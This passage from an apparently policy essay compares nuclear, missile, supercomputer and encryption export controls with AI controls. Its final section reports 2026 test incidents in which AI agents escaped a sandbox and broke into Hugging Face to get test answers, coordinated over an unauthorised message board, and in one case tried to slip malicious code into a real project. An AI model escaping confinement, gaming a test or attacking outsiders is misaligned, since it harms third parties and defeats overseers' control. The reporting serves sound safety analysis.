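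Each follower's wait consisted of the years before its government decided to build a bomb and the years the work then took. The table separates these two periods, using dates from Hymans's list of weapons projects.

| State | Years from 1945 to the decision | Years from the decision to the bomb | Total lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| United Kingdom | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| France | 9 | 6 | 15 |
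| China | 10 | 9 | 19 |
| Israel | 13 | 15 | 28 |
| India | 19 | 10 | 29 |
| South Africa | 29 | 5 | 34 |
| Pakistan | 27 | 18 | 45 |
| North Korea | 35 | 29 | 64 |

Some of these dates are guesses, because several states worked in secret. Even so, well over half of the total waiting time passed before states decided to build anything. Some governments may have held back because the task looked hopeless, so the first column may reflect difficulty as well as demand. The table also omits the many industrial countries that never started, for which the lag is 81 years and growing.

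### Controls on material and equipment

Nuclear controls concentrate on highly enriched uranium and plutonium, because a bomb needs one or the other, and on the plants that make them. Less than 1 percent of natural uranium is the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and a weapon usually needs about 90 percent. A gas centrifuge raises that share a little by spinning uranium gas at roughly the speed of sound, which pushes the heavier atoms outwards, so a plant passes the gas through many centrifuges in turn. To get plutonium, a state runs uranium through a reactor and then extracts the plutonium from the used fuel, a step called reprocessing.

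In 1974, India exploded a nuclear device containing plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use, which showed the weakness of the early rules. The main exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Its members agreed to sell listed goods only under international inspection and to be especially restrained in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology.

The group could bind only its own members, and a single theft created a supplier outside it. In the 1970s the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands, where he had worked for a contractor to the European enrichment company Urenco. Pakistan used them to build its own enrichment programme. *Importing the Bomb* (Kroenig, 2009) reports that from 1987 to 2002 Pakistan, with Khan's help, passed sensitive technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Of the three, only North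 Korea built a bomb. Iran had not done so after decades of work, and Libya gave up its programme, which suggests that designs and equipment were only part of what a state needed.

### What kept the number down

Kroenig tested whether foreign help makes states more likely to acquire nuclear weapons. The study covers 156 countries from 1945 to 2000 and counts help as "sensitive" if it involved bomb design, large amounts of weapons-grade material, or an enrichment or reprocessing plant. Kroenig used a hazard model, which estimates how each factor changes a non-nuclear state's chance of acquiring the bomb in a given year. Sensitive help raised that chance by 711 percent, or about eightfold. Among states that already had a weapons programme, it raised the chance by 338 percent. Passing a certain level of industrial capacity had a larger effect, raising the chance about thirtyfold.

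Only nine countries acquired the bomb in those years, three of them with sensitive help, so the figures are rough. Kroenig's standard error implies that the true effect could be anywhere from twofold to 28-fold. Eight of the 12 recipients on Kroenig's list have never had a bomb. One is Egypt, which is listed as having received French help with reprocessing, although Kroenig also writes that Egypt failed because suppliers turned it away. *Nuclear Assistance Does Not Cause Nuclear Proliferation*, by Bowen, Tariq and Weisfeiler, reports that the result disappears when the model includes a broader measure of national strength. If so, some of the apparent effect may arise because stronger states are more likely to receive help.

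Researchers also disagree about whether civilian nuclear help makes weapons more likely to spread. Using data on more than 2,000 agreements for peaceful nuclear cooperation, the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann found that states receiving such help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to succeed, especially if they faced security threats. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* disagrees, arguing that a power programme gives a state useful skills but also makes a secret weapons effort easier to detect and sanctions more painful.

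Hymans asks why later nuclear weapons projects have done worse than earlier ones. Of 17 serious projects, the seven that began before 1970 all succeeded, after about seven years on average. Of the ten that began later, only three had succeeded by the time Hymans wrote, and those took about 17 years on average. If the bomb were getting easier to build, the later projects should have succeeded faster and more often.

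In a later essay, *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, Hymans blames bad management for the failures of later weapons projects. The early projects mostly gave scientists control over their own work, but in many later ones, rulers interfered in technical decisions and rewarded loyalty over competence. Iraq spent about a billion dollars in the 1980s and produced no highly enriched uranium. China succeeded despite Mao's politics because the general in charge protected the experts. Hymans gives the NPT only part of the credit for slowing the spread, since its inspections were weak until the early 1990s and projects had been failing long before that.

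The 17-year average combines South Africa's five years with Pakistan's 18 and North Korea's 29, so it is a weak basis for a trend. Another reason for the slowdown may be that the countries best able to build a bomb quickly, such as Germany and Japan, were not trying. There is some support for this in Kroenig's model, where having a nuclear-armed ally cut a state's chance of acquiring the bomb by about 80 percent, though the estimate is only weakly significant.

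Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT and former State Department adviser, thinks the technical barrier is largely gone. *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) draws on the histories of centrifuge programmes in about 20 countries and on once-secret American and British studies. Kemp's team also interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen nations. Fourteen countries had obtained centrifuges with very modest resources, according to Nextgov's *Expert: Curbing Tech Transfers Isn't Stopping Nuclear Proliferation* (2014). Many of them, including Italy and Sweden, never made a weapon.

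Enriching uranium had become much cheaper. The wartime complex at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. By the 1960s, a few engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a centrifuge plant that would fit in a school cafeteria, run on one diesel generator and make enough uranium for one bomb a year. Such a plant might have cost $20 million in 2014, according to an article by Kemp quoted in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025).

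Kemp concludes that states forgo the bomb mainly because they feel safe enough, value their ties with countries that oppose proliferation, or think it would damage their standing. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, Kemp accepts a version of Hymans's argument that institutions in Libya, and possibly Iraq, were too weak to run the research. Kemp and Hymans still disagree about how many other countries face that obstacle. On either account, export controls were not the main reason for the slowdown after the 1970s. They probably slowed the spread most in the first decades, when few countries could make the equipment themselves.

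*Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* gives the controls more credit. It counts seven new nuclear states in the early Cold War, two in the late Cold War and no net increase afterwards, and attributes the decline to great powers learning to restrict supply together. It predicts more proliferation as their relations worsen. Recent diplomacy fits that prediction, although the number of nuclear states has not yet risen. Goodman (2026) reports in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* that the May 2026 conference deadlocked over Iran, the third in a row to fail over a regional dispute. Levite and Dalton (2026), in *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold*, see states that stop just short of a weapon as a growing problem.

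Force has a mixed record too. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981. Hymans argues that the reactor was not a real threat and that the attack made Iraq's scientists enthusiastic about building a bomb. The plan by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang could backfire in the same way, because it relies on threats to sabotage rival AI projects.

### The missile regime

Long-range missiles were already an old technology when governments tried to control their spread. Germany's V-2 first flew in 1942, and seven industrial countries founded the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) in 1987. The MTCR, which had 35 members by 2018, is a voluntary agreement on export rules, not a treaty.

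The strictest rules apply to missiles that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. Spector (2018), in *The Missile Technology Control Regime and Shifting Proliferation Challenges*, explains that 500 kilograms is the weight of a fairly crude nuclear weapon and 300 kilometres is the strategic distance in the smallest regions where someone might use one. Members normally refuse to export such missiles and never sell factories for them. They review sales of less sensitive parts case by case. The threshold is a fixed-capability target. Unlike the computing threshold in the AI Diffusion Rule, it stays meaningful as engineering improves, because a missile that could carry a crude bomb 300 kilometres in 1987 can still do so.

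Several missile programmes ended after 1987. Argentina, Egypt and Iraq abandoned their joint Condor II missile in 1990, Brazil stopped two programmes in the early 1990s, and South Africa ended its programme in 1994. In *Stemming the Spread of Missiles*, Karp estimates that about a dozen countries were considering intercontinental missiles in the late 1980s, but only four were in 2012. For most of the countries that gave up, the delay has lasted decades.

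India, Iran, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan, all outside the regime at the time, later built longer-range missiles. The founders had also given up on controlling the Soviet Scud before the regime began, because about a dozen countries already had it. North Korea later exported Scuds and larger missiles and helped Iran learn to make its own. As the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium points out, rules on transfers hardly affect a country once it can build the whole missile. Controls on cruise missiles also weakened as the technology became simpler and the regime's own members used it more.

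The regime's share of the credit is uncertain. Spector acknowledges that changes of government, the end of the Cold War and the 1991 Gulf War helped in nearly every success. One success he lists is doubtful. He writes that China decided in 1992 not to send M-11 missiles to Pakistan, but Karp writes that China supplied them in 1992 and 1993. An article from the Arms Control Association calls the achievements "minimal at best and dubious at worst".

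The best quantitative evidence is Barkley's *Ballistic Missile Proliferation* (2008), which covers 119 countries from 1967 to 1997. It found that a country was more likely to acquire ballistic missiles when more of its neighbours had them. The norms that grew out of the MTCR reduced the likelihood of acquisition, but not by enough to offset the effect of neighbours' missiles. This fits the history, in which the regime did best with countries whose reasons for wanting missiles were already fading and worst with those facing a dangerous rival.

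### Which features carried the delay

Four physical and commercial features made these controls workable, at least for a time. The table compares them with the three things a government might try to control in AI.

| Feature | Nuclear weapons | AI chips | Model weights | Training methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce physical input | Yes, and every bomb needs more of it | Yes, in advanced lithography machines and memory | No | No |
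| Visible facilities | Reactors, yes; small centrifuge plants, hardly | Large data centres, yes; single servers, no | No | No |
| Few suppliers | Yes, until Khan's network | Yes, for the best chips | Only before publication or theft | Only while they stay secret |
| Costs that fall slowly | Yes | No, for any fixed level of ability | No, since running a model keeps getting cheaper | No, since better methods drive costs down |

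The spread of missiles is easier to control than that of chips but harder to control than that of nuclear weapons. Missile tests are easy to see, and few countries export large rocket engines, but missiles need no material as scarce as plutonium.

Chips in large quantities pass the first three tests. Model weights pass only one, and only until somebody publishes or steals them. Training methods are like the centrifuge designs that Khan took, but a company can usually adopt a new method much faster than Pakistan could build a centrifuge plant.

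Enrichment did get much cheaper, so the comparison in the fourth row depends on how fast the cost fell. Suppose, for illustration, that enriching enough uranium for one bomb a year cost a thousand times less in 2014 than in 1945. The cost would then have fallen by a factor of about 1.1 a year. For AI, a thousandfold fall would take two and a half years at the central estimate of a factor of 15 a year, and a little over six years at the low estimate of three. Nuclear diplomats had decades to build treaties, alliances and inspections while the technical barrier gradually fell.

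Weak demand also caused much of the delay, and no AI control has that advantage. Most governments decided they were better off without the bomb, whereas nearly every government and large company wants capable AI. Bad management, the obstacle Hymans identifies, is also weaker for AI. A weapons project has to keep thousands of specialists working well for years, and the Chinese technicians who helped Pakistan with enrichment stayed until the plant was fully running. A downloaded model already contains much of its developers' skill. Bad management could still ruin an attempt to train a frontier model, but it is much less of an obstacle to someone who only wants to use one.

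### The nuclear comparison and the reply about chips

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) gives three reasons for rejecting the comparison. AI has uses throughout the economy, while the most important strategic use of nuclear fission is in weapons. AI also has no input that a few countries can withhold the way they can withhold plutonium. Finally, a state either has a nuclear weapon or doesn't, while the value of AI rises gradually with its quality.

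The usual reply to the second point is that advanced chips are such an input, because making them depends on TSMC's factories and on lithography machines from one Dutch company, ASML. AI Frontiers answers that smugglers have moved large numbers of chips into China, that Chinese companies may eventually copy the technology, and that better algorithms reduce the number of chips a developer needs.

The answer about algorithms is the strongest of these. Smuggling alone does not invalidate the comparison, because Khan's network smuggled too and the nuclear regime survived. Uranium ore is fairly common, so AI Frontiers is wrong to treat nuclear material as scarce by nature. The difficult step is turning ore into bomb material, which is a kind of manufacturing. Chips may be the tighter manufacturing bottleneck, since 14 countries obtained basic centrifuges with modest resources and no company has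 yet matched ASML's best machines.

The comparison with nuclear weapons stops holding once a model has been built. Anyone who gets the model's weights can copy them for almost nothing, whereas a hundred bombs need a hundred times as much enriched uranium as one, and a thief who steals a bomb can't copy it. Chip controls can therefore work somewhat like nuclear controls between states, but the nuclear record is a poor guide to stopping a small group that has a published model.

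The point about gradual value holds for economic and military strength, but less well for dangers with a threshold, such as helping a novice make a pathogen, because the first model to cross that threshold is more like a state's first bomb.

AI Frontiers' first point is the hardest to answer. Countries that renounced nuclear weapons could keep nuclear power because inspectors can usually tell a power programme from a weapons programme. Nobody can separate peaceful AI from dangerous AI as clearly, so a country that accepted strict limits on AI would also give up much of its economic benefit.

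Governments can still make restraint more attractive. For autonomous weapons, Trager suggests letting a few powers keep the technology while they police its spread and give security guarantees to states that go without it. The missile regime also grew through bargains. According to Karp, Brazil joined in 1995 after winning American help with its space rockets, and South Korea joined in 2001 after assurances that it could keep shorter-range missiles and build satellite launchers. The AI Diffusion Rule contained a similar but smaller bargain, under which a country that signed a security agreement could have imported twice as many chips. Such offers can influence a government that wants chips or protection, but they give a criminal group with a downloaded model no reason to hold back.

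## Supercomputers, encryption and earlier general technologies

Computers and software resemble AI more closely than nuclear weapons do, because computers sell by the million and get cheaper every year, and anyone can copy software for almost nothing. Few customers need weapons-grade uranium, so exporters can keep track of most of it. For decades the US government tried to keep the fastest computers and the strongest encryption from its adversaries, while American companies sold slower machines and weaker programs almost everywhere.

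### How the supercomputer limit rose a thousandfold

From 1949 the United States and its allies coordinated restrictions on exports to the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom. Until the mid-1980s these restrictions covered nearly every computer. Then personal computers became mass-market products, and in January 1985 the Commerce Department stopped controlling exports of basic models such as IBM's PC-XT. It kept controls on supercomputers, which came almost entirely from American and Japanese companies.

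In *Building on the Basics* (1995), a Stanford study for the Commerce and Defense Departments, Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart judged that these controls had worked very well during the Cold War. They knew of few cases in which an adversary had secretly obtained and used a Western supercomputer.

The government defined a supercomputer by its speed in millions of theoretical operations a second, or Mtops. In 1992 it set the limit at 195 Mtops, which engineers' desktop workstations soon exceeded. When Bill Clinton visited the computer maker Silicon Graphics in early 1993, an employee challenged him to raise the limit because her company's workstations were already above it.

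GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) describes the four tiers into which the Clinton administration sorted countries for computer exports in January 1996. Exports to Western Europe and Japan needed no licence. Exports to a second tier, including much of Asia, Africa and Latin America, needed one only above 10,000 Mtops. The third tier had 50 countries, among them China, Russia, India and Israel, with a lower limit for military buyers than for civilian ones. Sales to the fourth tier, which included Iran, Iraq and Libya, were essentially banned. The table shows the limit for countries like China and Russia. Most of its figures come from *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006).

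| Date of decision | Speed above which a sale needed a licence |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 Mtops |
| February 1994 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 for civilian buyers, 2,000 for military buyers |
| July 1999 | 12,300 for civilian buyers, 6,500 for military buyers |
| February 2000 | 20,000 for civilian buyers |
| August 2000 | 28,000 for all buyers |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

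GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) counts seven revisions since 1993, which together raised the limit nearly a thousandfold. The limit rose by an average factor of about 2.4 a year, but unevenly. The civilian limit stayed at 7,000 Mtops for more than three years, then rose 27-fold in two and a half years. Goodman and colleagues had noticed that officials tended to delay reviews until industry pressure built up, and recommended a review at least once a year. In July 1999 the administration promised one every six months, according to the Federal Register's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000).

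By 2004 a new desktop computer ran at 6,000 to 12,000 Mtops. Many home computers were therefore faster than machines that a Chinese university would have needed a licence to buy five years earlier. The government changed its unit of measurement in 2006, according to the Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006). BIS raised the limit again after a report to Congress in February 2011.

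### A test for whether a limit can work

Goodman and colleagues argue that a speed limit makes sense only under three conditions. Some important military work must need a very fast computer, an adversary must have the skill to do that work, and the computer must have features that allow governments to control it. A workable limit then has to fall within a range:

*fastest computer that adversaries can get anyway < limit < speed that the military work needs*

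In mid-1995 they put the left-hand side at 4,000 to 5,000 Mtops. One cluster of military uses began at about 7,000 and another, including battlefield weather forecasting and defence against anti-ship missiles, at about 10,000. That left room for a limit, but they expected the left-hand side to reach 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997, so controls could keep the first group of uses out of reach for only about two years. The right-hand side also falls slowly for any given task, because better algorithms do the same work with less computing. The same two trends make today's AI abilities cheaper to reproduce.

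To decide which computers adversaries could get anyway, Goodman and colleagues looked at six features:

- **Size.** Small machines are easy to move and need no special building.
- **Age.** Owners resell old machines, and the maker loses track of them.
- **Ease of upgrading.** A buyer can import a small version legally and add processors later.
- **Numbers.** A maker can keep track of a dozen machines. Companies' estimates of when this becomes difficult ranged from 200 machines to several thousand.
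- **Sales channels.** A maker that sells through dealers may never learn who the final customer is.
- **Price.** Many universities and company departments can afford a machine that costs less than about half a million dollars.

The weakest part of the study was its assumption that a popular computer model became uncontrollable two years after it first went on sale. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) objected that the study had no data on how many machines leaked to adversaries and had not estimated the cost of tracking them. GAO also found that American companies dominated the market abroad, and that countries like China could not readily buy computers above 2,000 Mtops elsewhere without restrictions.

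At a Senate hearing on the report, GAO's Harold Johnson said that the Commerce Department had dismissed foreign availability as an outdated Cold War concept. According to the hearing record, the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *GAO Report on High Performance Computers* (1999), Commerce had told Congress six months earlier that, to be effective, controls had to stay above the level available abroad. But Goodman and colleagues were mainly worried about losing track of American machines, so GAO's finding did not refute them.

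Some buyers got around the controls, though investigators sometimes caught them. An IBM subsidiary illegally sent 17 computers to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory and paid an $8.5 million fine. A Sun Microsystems computer turned up at a Chinese military research institute and was returned to the United States. Nobody knows how many cases investigators missed, because China did not allow inspectors to check on exported computers until 1998.

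The government's 7,000 limit for civilian buyers fell within the study's recommended range, but its 2,000 limit for military buyers was well below the lowest level that Goodman and colleagues thought enforceable. Officials could not explain to GAO how they had arrived at the military limit.

### Clusters of ordinary computers

The controls applied to individual machines, but engineers learned to link many cheap ones into a cluster. Goodman and colleagues mostly left clusters out of their calculation because the connections between the computers were ten to a hundred times worse than those inside a supercomputer. Clusters did well on jobs that split into independent pieces, but often did badly on jobs such as weather prediction, where the pieces must constantly exchange data.

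They expected the uncontrollable level to pass 16,000 Mtops by the end of the decade. But in May 1999, a Commerce Department advisory committee reported that people had built clusters of up to about 70,000 Mtops from off-the-shelf parts, two and a half times the limit the government set the following year. In 2000, GAO concluded that the whole system was ineffective and published a photograph of a cluster at a research centre in India.

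Yet in 2002 GAO found that the government had raised the limit again without giving Congress the full justification the law required. The White House had justified the increase to 190,000 Mtops by predicting that ten companies would soon sell servers of that speed. GAO contacted all ten and found only one, Unisys, that made them. The prediction had come from the industry, which wanted the higher limit. GAO also pointed out that the change would let countries such as China buy computers they had struggled to build.

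GAO's two findings are compatible. Los Alamos scientists had told GAO that a cluster was much easier to build than to run, and the Defense Department concluded in 2001 that clusters could not match single supercomputers. A control that adversaries can get around may still slow them down and tie up skilled staff. The 2002 increase gave up that advantage before the market had made it worthless.

Controls on supercomputers encouraged self-reliance in India without producing a serious competitor. In 1986 the Indian weather service obtained an American Cray supercomputer under security conditions that barred the country's other scientists from using it. Partly for that reason, Indian institutes built their own machines from commercial processors and exported some. But by 1995, according to Goodman and colleagues, American machines too common to control were faster than nearly everything non-Western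 countries had built.

For nuclear weapons, the benefit of the controls depended on the buyer. A 1998 Department of Energy study, summarised by GAO, found that fast computers would help China's weapons programme most, especially if a treaty banned nuclear tests. A country making its first simple bomb needed only personal computers. McLoughlin and Fergusson note that the designers of the first atomic weapons used slide rules. Like today's chip controls, the supercomputer limits could hold back an advanced state but not an actor who needed only an ordinary computer.

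### Encryption and the 40-bit limit

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Each extra bit in the key doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper may have to try. In the early 1990s the US government classed strong encryption as a munition, but from 1992 it let companies export mass-market software with keys of up to 40 bits. A computer testing a million keys a second can try every 40-bit key in 13 days. It would need about 2,300 years for the 56-bit keys of the government's own standard at the time, and far longer for 128-bit keys.

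Strong encryption was already available abroad. In June 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released a free program, Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), and copies soon reached other countries over the internet. Volunteers in Europe and New Zealand helped write the next version, which appeared in 1992 with a 128-bit Swiss cipher. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for about three years, then dropped the case without charging him. Because the export rules did not cover printed books, MIT Press published the program's source code as a book, and in 1997 supporters in Europe scanned a later edition to produce a legal international version.

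Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, challenged the rules in court in 1995, arguing that source code was a form of speech. A federal appeals panel agreed in May 1999. The full court decided to rehear the case, but the government changed its rules first, so the panel's decision never became a binding precedent. *On 40-bit encryption* (Harris, 2014), a post to a cryptography mailing list, calls the case the main reason for the change. A reply under the same title points out that the case covered published source code, not finished products such as browsers, and lists other pressures, including banks that demanded 128-bit browsers.

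The government gave way on encryption exports in stages. At the end of 1998 it allowed exports of 56-bit products to almost everyone, and of stronger products to banks, medical organisations and online merchants, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2000 Foreign Policy Report* (2000). The Bureau's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), which took effect in January 2000, allowed exports of encryption of any strength to companies and private individuals. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* notes that products still needed a technical review and countries on the terrorism list remained excluded. Diffie and Landau (2000), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, write that the computer industry saw the new rules as a victory.

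The controls did delay the spread of strong encryption in mass-market products. In the mid-1990s Netscape, the leading browser company, offered a 128-bit version in the United States and a 40-bit version elsewhere. Most people use whatever their software provides, so for about five years most foreign customers had weak protection. This helped intelligence agencies that read large amounts of ordinary traffic. But the controls had the least effect on the users who most worried the government, such as terrorist groups and foreign armies, because any of them that wanted strong encryption could have used PGP throughout.

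Export controls on encryption also caused damage that outlasted them. Web servers had to support both strong encryption and the weaker export-grade kind, and many still accepted the weaker kind long after 2000. In 2015 researchers announced two attacks, FREAK and Logjam, that could trick a modern browser and server into using the old export-grade keys. Breaking one of the keys that FREAK exposed cost about $100 in rented computing. American users were vulnerable too, since they used the same software as everyone else.

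Exporting a weakened AI model would not necessarily leave behind a similar flaw. The more likely harm is that foreign programmers would have worse tools for finding flaws in open-source software that American companies also depend on.

### Ding's argument that adoption matters more than invention

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that the country that gains the most power from a general-purpose technology is the one that adopts it most widely. General-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, improve for decades and change many industries. Wide adoption, he says, depends more on having many competent engineers than on having a few brilliant inventors. Ding therefore disputes an assumption often made by supporters of export controls, that the country that leads in inventing a technology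 will gain the most power from it.

Ding tests this against the theory that countries rise by dominating one fast-growing new industry. For each of three industrial revolutions, he asks whether growth came early or only after decades, whether the country that rose was ahead in invention or adoption, and whether a few industries or many drove the growth.

| Case | New industries that draw the most attention | What Ding thinks mattered more |
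|---|---|---|
| Britain's rise, about 1780 to 1840 | Cotton textiles | Iron machinery in many trades, and a large supply of skilled mechanics |
| America overtakes Britain, about 1870 to 1914 | Chemicals and electrical goods, where Germany was especially strong | Machine tools and interchangeable parts, which American mechanical engineers spread across industries |
| Japan's challenge to America, about 1960 to 2000 | Consumer electronics and memory chips, which Japan came to dominate | Wider use of computers in America, with more software engineers to support it |

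The Japanese case is the most useful test, because the rival theory implied that Japan would overtake the United States, and Japan didn't. Ding also finds evidence in recent cross-country data that countries with broader training in software engineering adopted computers more intensively. Three historical cases are still weak evidence for a general law. The United States also had a huge domestic market and plentiful resources, and Japan suffered a banking crisis in the 1990s, so it is hard to say how much the way technology spread contributed to either outcome.

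Muhaj and Kennedy (2026) apply a similar idea to American policy in *The AI Race Will Be Won in the Market*. They argue that the United States could build the best AI and still lose the world market to cheaper systems that are good enough, because most customers do not need a frontier model.

"Diffusion" in Ding's theory means adoption within a country's own economy, whereas the diffusion lag measures how long a new actor takes to get a capability. A government can change one without changing the other. If Ding is right, delaying Chinese models by a few months would have little effect on long-term economic power. Restricting China's computing capacity could have more, because factories and offices cannot use AI widely without enough chips to run it.

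The strongest objection to applying Ding's theory to AI is that the technologies he studied, such as electric motors, could not improve themselves. Factory owners also took decades to rebuild their plants around electric motors. AI systems already write software and help with research. If they come to run most AI research, the leader could turn a small lead into a large one before widespread adoption had time to matter. AI could also do some of the slow work of adoption, such as rewriting a company's old software. But regulation, construction and changes in customers' habits would still take time, so Ding's pattern might hold for the wider economy even if it failed for the technical race.

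Ding's evidence is about economic power and does not transfer directly to catastrophic risk. National productivity depends on what millions of firms do, but one group misusing AI or one company losing control of it could cause a catastrophe even if few others had adopted it. The theory is most relevant to rivalry between states, and even there a military advantage can come much sooner than an economic one. The few atomic bombs the United States had in 1945 transformed its military position long before nuclear power produced any economic benefit.

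### Applying these cases to AI

By Goodman and colleagues' criteria, a single AI server is about as hard to control as a workstation was in 1995. It is small enough to move, dealers sell it, owners can link it to others, and Nvidia makes enough chips for hundreds of thousands of servers a year. A data centre large enough for frontier training is much easier to control. The American rule of November 2026 adds up the chips in linked data centres, which avoids the earlier mistake of counting machines individually.

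Any fixed limit on AI computing power will become outdated faster than the supercomputer limits did. Suppose a government sets a limit at ten times the computing power that uncontrolled buyers can assemble. If their effective power grows by a factor of 2.4 a year, the rate at which the supercomputer limit rose, they reach it in 2.6 years. At the central estimate for AI training, a factor of 15 a year, they could train an equivalent model after ten months. Muhaj and Kennedy prefer licences tied to compute thresholds over broad bans on hardware. Such licences would need the frequent reviews that officials in the 1990s kept postponing, and those reviews could not rely only on evidence from companies that want to sell more.

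Under a 2018 American law, officials deciding whether to control an emerging technology must weigh its development abroad, the control's effect on American developers, and how well the control would limit the technology's spread (Cremean, 2025, *AI Export Controls*). Cremean concludes that controls on AI hardware have marginal short-term benefits at best and that those on AI software have limited effectiveness. For catastrophic risk, officials would also need to estimate how long a control will last and what defenders can finish in that time. A two-year delay could be enough time to patch critical software, even though it would be a poor result for a policy meant to be permanent.

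As with PGP, nobody can withdraw model weights once they are published. But PGP ran on any home computer, so controls on hardware and hosting could not have limited its use as they can with a model as large as Kimi K3. The law may also treat weights differently, because the appeals panel in Bernstein's case emphasised that programmers use source code to explain ideas to each other, and people cannot read model weights in that way.

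The encryption controls worked on mass-market products for about five years because few people replace the software they are given, though critics often cite the controls as proof that such policies fail. Restrictions on the hacking abilities of ordinary AI products could work the same way against casual attackers, who matter most to the case for control in Commey's model. They would also affect the many defenders who use standard products, and in the 1990s the people who went without protection were mostly law-abiding users like these.

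## Slowing the leading developers

Export controls and limits on publishing weights could not have prevented the most alarming AI incidents of July 2026. The models that caused them were still held by the organisations testing them, so the incidents did not depend on anyone else obtaining the technology.

### Harm that needs no diffusion

The break-in at Hugging Face that month started inside OpenAI, during a test of how well its models could hack. According to OpenAI (2026), the two models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that the company never meant to release. OpenAI had confined them to computers cut off from the internet, but they got out. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test and broke in to get them.

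According to OpenAI's technical report, the incident began on 8 July, when agents in the test got past the controls and onto the internet, and the break-in took place on 11–13 July. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July, three days before OpenAI detected the suspicious activity behind it. There had been earlier warnings. Agents in other runs had reached the internet without permission by 26 May, and an internal team noticed some cases around then. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity from an earlier run of the same hacking test, and on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken over an internal system, so they shut it down. The tests resumed two days later.

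The damage was small. The agents obtained credentials and some internal data and copied four private collections of code. Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered public models or datasets, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. The agents' teamwork worried outside investigators more. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, describes agents coordinating for days over an unauthorised message board in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

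AISI had a similar problem with one of its own tests that month. Lagonsin's *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (2026) reports that AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times across seven models, with internet access on and misuse filters off. In ten of the runs, a model acted against real people or organisations outside the exercise. There were 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances*. In the most serious one, the model tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. The project's developer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that when AISI replayed the scenario, telling the model its target was a real, unrelated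 person did not lower the rate of attacks.

Anthropic found four incidents in its own hacking tests. An outside partner had misconfigured the test environment, so Claude was on the open internet while its instructions described a simulation. Because Claude had been misinformed, these incidents are weaker evidence of misconduct than the cases involving OpenAI's agents, which broke through barriers, and Mythos 5, which went beyond its task using access that AISI had deliberately given it.

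None of these models was beyond human control, since ordinary security staff stopped the worst attack. All of them ran without the safeguards that customers' versions have, and OpenAI thinks its safeguards would have flagged the Hugging Face attack. But developers have to test without safeguards to learn what a model can do, so this danger begins as soon as a model exists. Delaying the next model would not have fixed the problem by itself. OpenAI had an alert eleven days before the Hugging Face incident began, but it had no rule that such an alert stops the test.

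### Amodei's case for a slower frontier

In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), gave two reasons for slowing the whole industry. The first was the Hugging Face incident. He warned that a group of more capable agents with the same faults could take over the entire internet within six to 12 months by building a network of hijacked machines. The second was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors.

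The essay proposes three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its promises. Anthropic committed to this step immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

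Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone effectively. He compares studying their risks to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can examine, so he believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger. The earlier arithmetic on exposure required this condition, since a delay helps only if the safety work can begin before the dangerous system exists. The July incidents support him on that point, because they gave researchers real cases of cheating and coordination to study. It is still uncertain whether remedies found on these models will work on much stronger ones.

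In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned the plan into five principles for legislation. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post, sets out what they would require of companies at or near the frontier:

- **Risk assessment.** A company assesses the risks whenever it starts to train a frontier model or use one internally, as well as before release.
- **Testing and auditing.** Government or licensed outside testers can block a release or an internal training run.
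- **Embedded evaluators.** Outsiders work inside the company, as bank supervisors do.
- **A speed limit.** A company must wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
- **Pacing the frontier.** A company may not train or deploy models beyond certain thresholds of ability without matching gains in safety and security.

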